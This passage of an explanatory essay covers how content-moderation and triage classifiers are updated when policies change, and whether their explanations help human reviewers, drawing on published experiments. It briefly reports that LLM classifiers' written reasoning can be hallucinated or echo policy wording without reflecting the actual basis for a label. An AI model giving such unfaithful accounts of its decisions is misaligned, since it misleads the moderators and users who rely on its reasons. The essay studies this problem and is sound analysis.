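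A written reason from an LLM can repeat the policy's wording in a removal notice without showing that the policy determined the decision. It may still look the most complete of the three, because it can name the rule and discuss the post fluently. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations used the vocabulary of those definitions whichever label the models assigned. For the slur against Black people, "reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a post was *derogatory*.

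## What must change when a new concept or rule arrives?

Policies keep changing after a system is in use. A platform adds an exemption, doctors learn of a new symptom, or political scientists decide to split one category of event into two. How much work each change requires depends on whether the system already records the distinction the new policy makes.

A decision procedure gives two texts the same label if they have the same answers to every question. If a new policy requires different labels for two such texts, someone has to write a new question, because rearranging the existing ones cannot separate them. If the texts that need different labels already have different answers, editing the rules that combine the answers is enough.

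Suppose a platform uses the ten questions of xList-Hate and decides to remove a post containing a slur only if the post also threatens someone. It can edit the decision tree, because slurs and threats have separate questions. But the ninth question is whether the speaker is serious, and not quoting, reporting or joking. A platform that wants to keep quotations and remove jokes must split that question, because a "no" could mean the post is either one.

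Sometimes a procedure lacks the concept entirely. In spring 2020, doctors learned that a sudden loss of smell was a sign of COVID-19. A triage procedure with questions only about fever, cough and breathlessness would have recorded the same three "no" answers for a patient whose only symptom was loss of smell as for a healthy person.

### One exemption in four designs

Suppose a platform removes posts that dehumanize a protected group, and now wants to exempt posts that quote such language in order to condemn it. The work depends on the design:

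| Design | Who does the work | What they retest | What may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier | Annotators relabel the training posts that contain such quotations, and engineers retrain the model | Labels for every kind of post | Decisions on posts that quote nothing |
| Expert tree | A policy writer adds a question and a branch | Every combination of answers, and a sample of answers to the new question | Other rules that the new branch bypasses |
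| Written criteria for an LLM | A policy writer adds a sentence | Labels for every kind of post | Decisions under other rules, or the model may ignore the sentence |
| Library of decided cases | Moderators find and relabel the affected cases | Posts that resemble those cases | Cases that the moderators missed keep counting towards removal |

Adding new examples isn't enough to update a learned classifier, because it still learns the old rule from the old examples. Suppose a new rule allows certain quotations that the old rule prohibited. If 900 training posts with these quotations are labeled "remove", adding 100 labeled "keep" leaves a nine-to-one majority for removal, so annotators have to find the 900 posts with outdated labels.

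Retraining can also change decisions unrelated to the exemption, as it did when Gomez and colleagues changed only the random seed. The platform could therefore remove some posts it previously allowed, even though the exemption makes its policy more lenient.

When a conflict database changes a definition, the change has to apply to old records as well as new ones. If researchers narrow the definition of a protest in 2026 and apply it only to new reports, protests will seem to have declined. A checklist makes this easy to fix when the change only moves the boundary between existing categories, because a program can apply the new rule to the stored answers without rereading any reports. A decision tree may not have stored the necessary answers, because it skips questions that aren't on a report's path.

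### The cost of maintaining rules

XCON, an expert system that the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure customers' orders, is the best-known example of the maintenance burden. It had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, and 6,200 seven years later. About half of the rules changed every year as DEC's products changed. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

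The rules in a large moderation system interact, as rules for configuring computers do, so a change that fixes one case can spoil another. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of rules.

Ripple-down rules are a method of limiting that damage. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* traces the method to years of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system. *Ripple Down Rules*, an annotated list of the founding papers, summarises Paul Compton and R. Jansen's argument for it. They held that experts can't explain how they reach a conclusion, and instead justify why it is correct in a particular context. A general rule that an expert states in an interview will therefore be incomplete, and the way to complete it is to add corrections as real cases expose its faults.

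When a rule gives a wrong label, the expert leaves it as it is and attaches an exception to it. The program applies the exception only to cases that satisfy the original rule, and the last satisfied rule on the path determines the label. After two corrections, part of a moderation policy might look like this:

- **Rule 1.** If the post compares a protected group to animals, remove it.
  - **Exception 1a.** But if it quotes the comparison in order to condemn it, keep it.
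    - **Exception 1b.** But if it also makes such a comparison of its own, remove it.
- **Rule 2.** If rule 1 doesn't apply and the post gives a private person's home address, remove it.
- Otherwise, keep it.

The moderators wrote rule 1 after seeing the post "[Group] are rats." The rule then removed "A councillor called [group] 'rats' last night. He should resign." The program showed a moderator both posts and prompted for a difference between them. The moderator answered that the new post quoted the comparison to condemn it, and this became exception 1a. Weeks later, someone wrote "He was wrong to call [group] 'rats'. Rats are cleaner." Exception 1a kept this post up, so a moderator added exception 1b. The new trace was "rule 1, exception 1a, exception 1b: remove".

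Attaching the exception to rule 1 keeps it from overriding rule 2. Suppose someone condemns a harasser by quoting his post, which includes a journalist's home address but no comparison to animals. Rule 1 doesn't apply, so the program skips exception 1a and removes the post that quotes him under rule 2. If the policy writer had instead put "keep posts that quote something in order to condemn it" at the top of an ordered list, the address would have stayed up.

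The protection would fail if the harasser's post contained both the address and a comparison to animals. Rule 1 would apply, exception 1a would keep the post, and the program would never reach rule 2, because it allows only one conclusion per case. *Paul Compton's home page* mentions the same restriction as the limitation of PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in clinical use, which had 2,000 rules for interpreting chemical pathology reports. Later versions of the method can reach several conclusions about a case, so rule 2 would still remove the address.

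Ripple-down rules have other drawbacks. If the rule against threats also needs an exemption for quotations, a moderator has to add it separately. The method also corrects only the errors that someone notices. Authors appeal when their posts are wrongly removed, but a post that is wrongly kept may never reach a moderator. And because each correction is local, the policy as a whole may become inconsistent without anyone noticing until someone lists the answer profiles again.

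### Editing the criteria that a model reads

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a written policy along with each text it classifies. The policy writer adds the exemption to that policy.

The method comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it by giving it policies and texts to label, and rewarding labels that matched the correct judgements of human experts. Such a reward can teach a model to use the policy, but it doesn't check whether the written reasoning is faithful. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, adds that the raw reasoning is for developers and safety staff, not general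 users, so a platform shouldn't paste it into a removal notice.

In an internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the general-purpose models they were built from. The extra training helped, but both models still mislabeled more than half of the texts under at least one policy. Safety Reasoner succeeded on 52.2%.

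OpenAI says the models can still be less accurate than a well-trained classifier, especially on complex risks. It also says they are slow and need a lot of computing power, which makes it hard to run them on everything a platform publishes. In some of OpenAI's recent product launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total computing power.

To reduce the cost, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first for some subjects, such as self-harm, and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. This brings back part of the problem that written criteria were meant to solve. If a new rule covers posts that the small classifier doesn't flag, Safety Reasoner doesn't receive them, so the rule has no effect on those posts until engineers retrain the classifier.

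### Later tests of gpt-oss-safeguard

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller model on policies from 20 categories kept out of the training data for the paper's own model. The smaller model reached an F1 of 86.7% with low reasoning, 86.6% with medium and 77.7% with high. Its average time per text across all the paper's benchmarks rose from 8 seconds to 22 and then 63. A platform that raised reasoning from low to high after a difficult policy change could therefore wait about eight times as long for worse labels.

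The researchers work at the bank Capital One and were promoting their own guardrail, which scored 88.2%. But Gemma-4-26b, a general-purpose model they had no stake in, scored 88.8% and took only 4 seconds.

*SafePro* (2026), which tests whether models recognise unsafe instructions to AI agents in professional work, supports the same conclusion. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, given a custom policy, did much better than Qwen3Guard, whose categories are fixed. General-purpose models prompted as judges were even more accurate. Being able to read a policy is an advantage, but a platform doesn't necessarily need a specialised model to get it.

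### Checking an edited prompt

Whoever edits a policy also has to check that the new wording is better than the old. You, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-classifier*, recommend running both versions on the same set of texts with known labels and applying McNemar's test. Let b be the number of texts that only the old version labels correctly, and c the number that only the new version labels correctly. The statistic is

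χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If b is 10 and c is 30, then χ² = 400/40 = 10. If the two versions had the same error rate, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 10 would be unlikely.

After a policy change, someone has to update the labels in the test set before running this test. Otherwise the new version loses points each time it correctly applies the exemption.

The test also measures only the net change in accuracy, so it would have missed the labels that changed when He and colleagues reversed their codebook. A policy writer should also read the texts whose labels changed, especially those the edit shouldn't have affected.

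### Training a model on contradictory policies

After a sentence is added to the policy, a model may still label texts by its general concept of hate speech. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model released in December 2025, on the same texts under contradictory policies, so that the correct label for a text depended on the policy that came with it.

For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech or self-harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four variations ranging from permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per subject, each with its own labels for the same texts.

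Suppose five policies apply to one post, and the post breaks three of them. A model that ignores the policy has to give the same label every time, so it can be right in at most three of the five cases. To do better, it has to use the policy's wording. It could still take a shortcut by estimating how strict each policy is overall, but small changes between policies help prevent that. If two policies are identical except that one doesn't protect veterans, the model has to detect that difference to label a post about veterans correctly under both.

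The method requires clear policies, because a vague one lets the model rely on its general sense of what is offensive. To find unclear passages, Chakrabarti and colleagues had an LLM reword each policy, then had SafetyKit, a labelling tool based on GPT-4, apply both wordings to the same texts. They read the texts on which the labels differed, revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. They define a clear policy as one that people apply consistently, but this procedure measures how consistently SafetyKit applies it. If SafetyKit made the same mistake under both wordings, the labels matched and this review missed the text.

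The test used policies and texts that CoPE had not seen in training. These are the F1 scores in percent:

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech, external benchmark (Ethos) | 84 | 84 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 |

These results are impressive for a small model that labels a text in less than a fifth of a second. But the new policies were variations on its training policies, and the internal test labels came from the same process as the training labels, which probably favoured CoPE. On the external benchmark, it only tied with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The results are good evidence that CoPE can apply a changed definition within a familiar subject, but weaker evidence that it can handle a subject missing from its training.

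CoPE also returns only a 0 or a 1, with no reasons, and its developers tested it only in English. The two lead authors, Samidh Chakrabarti and David Willner, work at Zentropi, which sells a content-labelling service of this kind. But they released the model openly, so others can test it on their own policies.

### Changing the precedents

Policy writers can also leave the criteria out of the system and store decisions instead. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe such a system for RedNote, a Chinese social network. It classifies posts by how far they set men and women against each other, on a scale of safe, low, medium and high risk. It reaches a label in three steps:

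1. **Extraction.** A model called NoteCap turns the post into a short record that contains six to eight suspicious passages from the original, a summary of the main claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression, such as a complaint.
2. **Retrieval.** Another model converts the record into a list of numbers, and the program finds the 16 decided cases whose lists are most similar.
3. **Voting.** Each case has its own similarity threshold, and votes for its label only if the post is at least that similar. The label with the most votes wins, with ties broken by average similarity. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human.

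Suppose nine of the 16 cases reach their thresholds for a post, giving five votes for "high risk" and four for "safe". The platform then exempts factual accounts of one person's behaviour that don't generalise about men or women. Moderators find that three of the five high-risk cases qualify for this exemption and relabel them as safe. The post now gets seven votes for "safe" and two for "high risk", without any change to a model or prompt.

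The benchmark contains 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which changed label when the researchers introduced four exemptions. Besides factual accounts of individuals, these cover expressions of sadness such as missing a former partner, constructive views on relationships, and legal or safety advice. Lu and colleagues used 40,000 posts as the library and 5,000 for the final test. These are the average precision and recall over the four risk levels, in percent:

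| Method | Original policy: precision, recall | Revised policy: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6, 83.9 | 82.9, 82.8 |
| Fine-tuned classifier with retrieved examples (Class-RAG) | 79.5, 78.6 | 66.0, 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 77.2, 76.6 | 65.1, 65.6 |
| LLM with examples from a library that keeps the old labels | 64.9, 64.9 | 54.1, 53.8 |
| LLM with the policy but no examples | 49.8, 49.8 | 45.9, 46.1 |

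CaseLaw hardly lost any accuracy, while the fine-tuned classifier lost 11 to 12 points. But Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained that classifier on the revised labels, and judging by its scores, they probably didn't. A classifier that was 77% accurate and wasn't retrained would still be about 77% accurate on the four fifths of posts whose labels stayed the same. That gives 61% overall, plus a few points for old mistakes that happen to match the new labels, which is close to the reported 65.6%. The LLM whose library deliberately kept the old labels also lost about 11 points. So the comparison probably shows that new labels work better than old ones, not that editing a library works better than retraining.

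The LLM that received only the policy lost just four points, but it was much less accurate to begin with. Lu and colleagues tested only one model this way, so a stronger one might have done much better with the policy alone.

CaseLaw can be updated without training, but the paper's label "training-free" does not apply to the whole system. It depends heavily on NoteCap, which the researchers first trained on 100,000 annotated posts. On a smaller set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, precision for safe posts was 66.0% when the program compared the original posts and 85.6% when it compared NoteCap's records.

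Relabelling the cases is also a large job. If the changed posts are spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed new labels. Those labels already existed in the experiment, but on a real platform, moderators would search for affected cases by similarity and keyword and then read them. Lu and colleagues describe this procedure but don't measure how many affected cases it would miss.

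Anyone can see which cases counted in the vote and what label each one had. But a neural network determines which cases are similar, and the written rationale stored with each case has no effect on the vote. A post's author would learn that it resembled seven removed posts, but not which feature they shared or which rule it broke.

### Rules that depend on other rules

The quotation exemption is easy to state, but a model also has to work out which rules the exemption overrides. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. They wrote three policies for each conversation and asked models to list every rule the chatbot had broken.

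The simplest policies contain rules that a model can check one by one. In a privacy example, a chatbot breaks a rule by explaining how to use a person's social media posts without adding that this is general information, not legal advice. The next level adds exceptions and conditions. For example, if the user has an urgent deadline, the ordinary rule no longer applies, but the chatbot must tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. For the hardest level, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the policies with invented concepts and terms that the models could learn only from the policies themselves.

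They gave each model either the whole policy or one rule at a time. The figures are the percentage of conversations for which the model's list was exactly right:

| Model and method | Single rules | Dependent rules | Unfamiliar framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
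| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

An exact match is a strict standard because the policies averaged 16, 29 and 33 rules at the three levels. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5 would have judged about 96% of the rules correctly at each of the first two levels and 94% at the third. The fall from 54.0% to 35.3% between the first two levels could therefore come entirely from the larger number of rules, rather than from the exceptions being harder. The unfamiliar framework at the third level did make individual judgements worse. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the same calculation gives 94% for single rules and 87% for dependent ones, so the exceptions and conditions seem to have made its individual judgements less accurate.

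That model improved from 2.0% to 42.3% on dependent rules when it judged one rule at a time. Each rule came with the context it needed, so the model didn't have to find the relevant exceptions in a long document. Experts find those exceptions when they turn a policy into a tree. The result supports keeping the links between rules in ordinary code and asking the model narrower questions, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test a tree.

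The errors also show what to check after an edit. With single rules, models matched words in the conversation and missed who had said them. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. With dependent rules, models often applied an exception because of one phrase, although the rest of the conversation showed it didn't apply. A platform that adds an exemption for quotations should therefore test it on posts that contain quotation marks but endorse what they quote.

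Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and other language models determined the correct answers by majority vote. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the answers they reviewed, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Zhang and colleagues didn't test people on the task, so nobody knows how often a trained moderator would produce a perfect list. The tested models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

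### When no question captures the concept

The patient who has lost her sense of smell is a harder case than an exemption because the old procedure gives no sign that anything is missing. It labels her message "routine". Her trace is complete, every answer in it is correct, and a check of all the answer profiles finds no fault.

Developers of expert systems recognised this problem early. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* aims to build a system that detects when a case is beyond its competence and requests help. CaseLaw does a simple version of this by sending a post to a human when no decided case is similar enough. But a message about a lost sense of smell may closely resemble old messages about a blocked nose, and CaseLaw would then count their "routine" labels as votes instead of sending the message to a human.

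You et al. suggest a way to search a whole collection for missing concepts. An LLM describes the topic of each text without a list of categories to choose from. The developer then tabulates how often each topic occurs under each existing label. If several hundred messages about loss of smell appear in the "routine" row, a doctor can decide whether they belong there. The table can show only how common a topic is, so the doctor still has to know whether it matters.

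Once someone has recognised the concept, adding it to a procedure is fairly easy. The doctor writes one question and decides where it goes in the tree, and an LLM can answer it for old messages as well as new ones. At the speed Girón and colleagues measured for their checklist, answering one new question about a million texts would take about a day and a half on one graphics processor.

Adding a category to a library of cases is harder because the new category starts with almost no precedents. When Lu and colleagues made the most common label in their library eight times as frequent as the rarest, recall for the worst-recognised label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. NoteCap may also leave out the only words that matter for the new concept, because it learned which passages to keep from annotations made before that concept existed. In that case, relabelling the library wouldn't help, and the developers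 would have to retrain the extraction model.

An LLM that reads written criteria needs only a sentence about the new symptom if it already understands the words. "Loss of smell" was new to triage procedures in 2020, but its meaning was familiar. A slur coined last month, or a legal category with its own definition, may be new to the model too. SafePyramid's results for unfamiliar frameworks suggest that models make more mistakes in such cases, even when given the definition. The policy writer should then break the definition into questions in ordinary words and test each on new examples before the platform acts on the answers.

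## Do readable procedures or explanations help people decide?

A classifier's label is often only advice. A moderator confirms a removal, a nurse reads a patient's message before telling them to stay home, and a researcher checks the coding. A trace or an explanation should help these people notice when the label is wrong. Whether it does depends on how people behave, so researchers have to test it with experiments.

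### Trust and warranted reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how confident they are in a system. Reliance is what people do with the system's outputs, and it is warranted when they accept the correct ones and reject the wrong ones.

A rise in acceptance is not enough to show that people decide better. Suppose moderators review 100 labels, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong, first without reasons and then with them:

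| | Label is right (70 posts) | Label is wrong (30 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator accepts it | Correct decision: 60 without reasons, 66 with | Wrong decision: 10 without reasons, 22 with |
| Moderator rejects it | Wrong decision: 10 without reasons, 4 with | Correct decision: 20 without reasons, 8 with |

The reasons raise acceptance from 70 labels to 88, but correct decisions fall from 80 to 74. If 95 of the 100 labels had been right, the same changes in acceptance rates would have raised correct decisions from about 85 to 91. The reasons would have looked helpful, although the platform would have made 95 correct decisions by following every label.

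Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that earlier studies crediting explanations with better decisions had used systems far more accurate than the participants. Anything that made people agree with the system therefore raised their accuracy.

### Highlighted words and visible formulas

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the classifier were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the classifier 84%. People who saw the classifier's label and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw words highlighted by LIME reached 88%, so the highlights did not improve accuracy.

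On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the average combined two opposite effects. On the book reviews, highlights improved accuracy even when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the classifier's mistakes were so obvious that participants learned to rely on it less.

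*Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested highlights on a task closer to moderation. Each of 480 participants read 48 Wikipedia discussion comments and estimated what share of other readers would find each one toxic, choosing from four bands. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model got wrong. Participants chose the right band 54.4% of the time without help, 52.5% with the model's prediction, and 52.4% with the prediction and highlights.

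Highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. When participants saw highlights without a prediction, estimates that were too low rose from 27.6% to 35.3% of all answers, and estimates that were too high fell from 17.9% to 13.3%. Carton and colleagues think people focused on the highlighted words and neglected the rest of the comment. The model made its prediction from the highlighted words alone, so the highlights were more faithful than most feature attributions, but they still weren't useful for catching errors.

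The best-known test of a transparent model used apartment prices instead of texts. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated what New York apartments had sold for. Everyone saw a model's predicted prices, but only some saw the formula that produced them. The simplest formula used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

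People who saw this formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of a longer formula. The models overvalued bathrooms, so they priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. People who could see a formula were worse at correcting this mistake and stayed closer to the model's price.

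The researchers had designed the apartment by reading the formula and working out where it would fail. Being able to read the formula therefore helped them find its fault in advance, but people who used the formula one case at a time missed it. The same could be true of an expert decision procedure, although a tree of questions may be easier to apply than a formula.

### Reasons written by language models

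Recent experiments mostly use paragraphs of explanation instead of highlights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted from a table of facts whether someone had a high income or whether a student had passed a course. They saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations didn't improve accuracy. People followed the predictions more often when they came with explanations, whether the predictions were right or wrong, much as in the experiments on beer reviews six years earlier.

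Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that an LLM's explanations helped people answer LSAT questions. Each participant answered ten questions with advice that was right on six. People who saw only the recommended answer accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the 60% participants would have scored by always following the advice.

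Each group had only 20 people, and the benefit didn't extend to visual puzzles. In a separate puzzle experiment, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. One plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT argument is on the page, so a reader can check each step. A reader can't check an explanation of someone's income this way, because age and occupation don't determine what a person earns. Text classification includes both kinds of question. A moderator can easily check whether a post contains a home address, but will find it harder to judge whether "flooding" is dehumanizing.

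Clinical experiments show how easily the benefit of better advice can be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation that comes with it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

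However, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where its diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It also didn't help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. They followed 30.4% of them when GPT-4 included its reasoning and between 25.0% and 30.6% when it didn't.

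*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* used only written admission records, which makes it closer to message triage. An LLM's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased lists greatly reduced the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it.

A different approach is to give people arguments for several answers instead of a reason for one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a suggested law with a short reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third worked without AI.

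When the AI was wrong, 46.0% of people with the single suggestion chose the right law, compared with 74.0% of those who saw the competing arguments. When the AI was right, people with the single suggestion did slightly better, at 86.7% against 82.0%, though this difference could be due to chance. If these rates held elsewhere, the single suggestion would produce more correct reports only if the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. People with the single suggestion were also faster, taking a median of 204 seconds against 236. The participants weren't lawyers, who might be harder to mislead.

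### Tests with professional moderators

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant words tagged by their role in the rule. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison. The tags resemble a shortened trace because they connect the post to the rule's conditions.

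The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the moderators' time, which would come to about 370 hours over a million posts. Quoting the rule saved no time, and 92% of the moderators said they ignored it or looked at it only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy, even when the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong one. Experienced moderators who know the policy may therefore be harder to mislead than the crowd workers in most experiments.

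Human annotators produced the tags, and the best model at the time was much less accurate at producing them. The professional moderators' decisions were also scored against crowd workers' labels, so some of the moderators' apparent errors may have been correct decisions.

Better explanations can help people judge harder posts. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave crowd workers explanations of the stereotypes that posts implied. On difficult toxic posts, machine-written explanations improved performance by 2.4% and expert-written ones by 7.2%.

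What people like in an explanation is a separate question from what helps them decide. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers to rate LLM-written explanations of abusive posts before and after seeing examples. Usefulness ratings fell by 48% and trustworthiness ratings by 64%. The models are now old, so current ones might disappoint people less. But 73% of the researchers wanted explanations to fit human reasoning and only 20% wanted them to fit the model's, so an explanation could satisfy most of them without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

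### Overload and official-looking rules

Auditors have good reason to put more trust in a readable procedure, because they have time to check it. But the Snapchat moderators spent about 18 seconds on a post, and at that speed a longer trace might take attention away from the post itself.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that something similar had happened with the apartments. People who saw the longer, eight-input formula did worst at predicting the model's output and the price. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people who saw the formula were no longer significantly worse at correcting the model. A moderation system could also flag posts with rare combinations of answers.

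Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. In the third apartment experiment, participants made their own estimates first, and the visible formula did no harm. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors only if they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis. Moderators who decide first may notice more mistakes but learn less from good advice.

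A tree can also look more complete than it is. When Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists a list of five possible diagnoses, the radiologists followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a long list discourages people from thinking of other possibilities, and they cite older research on how people judge the completeness of branching diagrams. If they are right, a nurse who reads a trace about fever, cough and breathlessness may be less likely to consider a lost sense of smell.

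Official-looking evidence can strongly influence experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer written questions about skin disease, before and after seeing an AI's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

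The physicians also judged whether the citations supported the AI's answer, which made a large difference to what they did next:

| Starting point | Desired response | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | Switch to the AI's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, AI wrong | Keep own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign citation support at random, so a persuasive wrong answer may have made its citations look better, rather than the reverse. Still, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to back the AI's mistake.

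By contrast, *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding that sources help people reject wrong answers from LLMs. The two results are compatible, because a source can expose an error when it plainly doesn't support the answer, as the 92.0% figure suggests. The danger comes from genuine sources that are misapplied.

A trace can have this fault. If a model wrongly answers that a post incites violence, the trace puts that "yes" beside a real rule that experts approved, and the rule's authority could make the answer look more reliable than it is. The Snapchat moderators didn't become less accurate when a wrong explanation quoted a rule. That is some evidence against the worry, but they knew the policy well and mostly ignored the quotation.

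Wrong suggestions can mislead experts even when no reasons are given. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. When its suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the product. Moderators could likewise come to trust a procedure more than it deserves if they begin with easy posts.

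### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares an expert decision procedure with a post-hoc explanation on the same texts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested decision trees and feature importance on 286 people, but as explanations of machine learning rather than as expert-written procedures. Roy and colleagues came closer. Experts in their study rated explanations based on the Columbia questions as more helpful than highlighted words, but the study measured opinions, not whether either explanation helped anyone catch a wrong label.

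A suitable experiment would randomly assign trained moderators to four groups. All would judge the same posts with the same labels, and only the reasons would differ:

- the label alone;
- the label and a shortened trace from the expert procedure;
- the label and words highlighted by a post-hoc method;
- the label and a reason written by an LLM.

The researchers would choose posts that the procedure and the learned classifier label the same way, including many that both label wrongly. A panel of experts would decide the correct labels, and the correct answer to each question, beforehand. Half of the traces could quote the official policy and half could state the same question in plain words, to test whether people defer to the rule's authority.

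The main results would be the share of right labels that moderators accept and the share of wrong ones they reject. Suppose they accept 40% of wrong labels with highlighted words and 30% with a trace. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would have to make about 350 decisions on wrong labels. If each moderator saw 20 wrong labels, 18 moderators per group would be enough if their decisions were independent. But some moderators are more trusting than others, so each moderator's decisions would be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the researchers would need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many moderators, or about 50 per group.

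A second experiment should then use the errors each system actually makes, because a procedure whose traces make errors easy to spot could still lead to worse decisions if it makes many more errors than the classifier.

### Disputing one answer

A user whose post was removed has a different task from the moderator. The user already knows what they meant and doesn't have to hurry through hundreds of other posts, but may never have read the policy.

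Suppose someone posts, "My landlord said [group] are vermin. Don't rent from him." The shortened trace lists two findings, that the post compares a protected group to animals and that the poster endorses the quotation. The poster can accept the first and dispute the second, so a reviewer has one question to reconsider. If the reviewer decides that the poster doesn't endorse the quotation, the written rule returns "keep".

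A highlight on "vermin" would tell the author much less. The platform may have misread the post, in which case the author should point out the condemnation, or it may prohibit the word even in quotations, in which case they should object to the policy.

A trace that omits a second, independent ground for removal would be misleading here. The author could win the argument about the quotation and then learn that the post also broke the rule on private addresses. The notice should list every ground that would have been enough on its own for removal.

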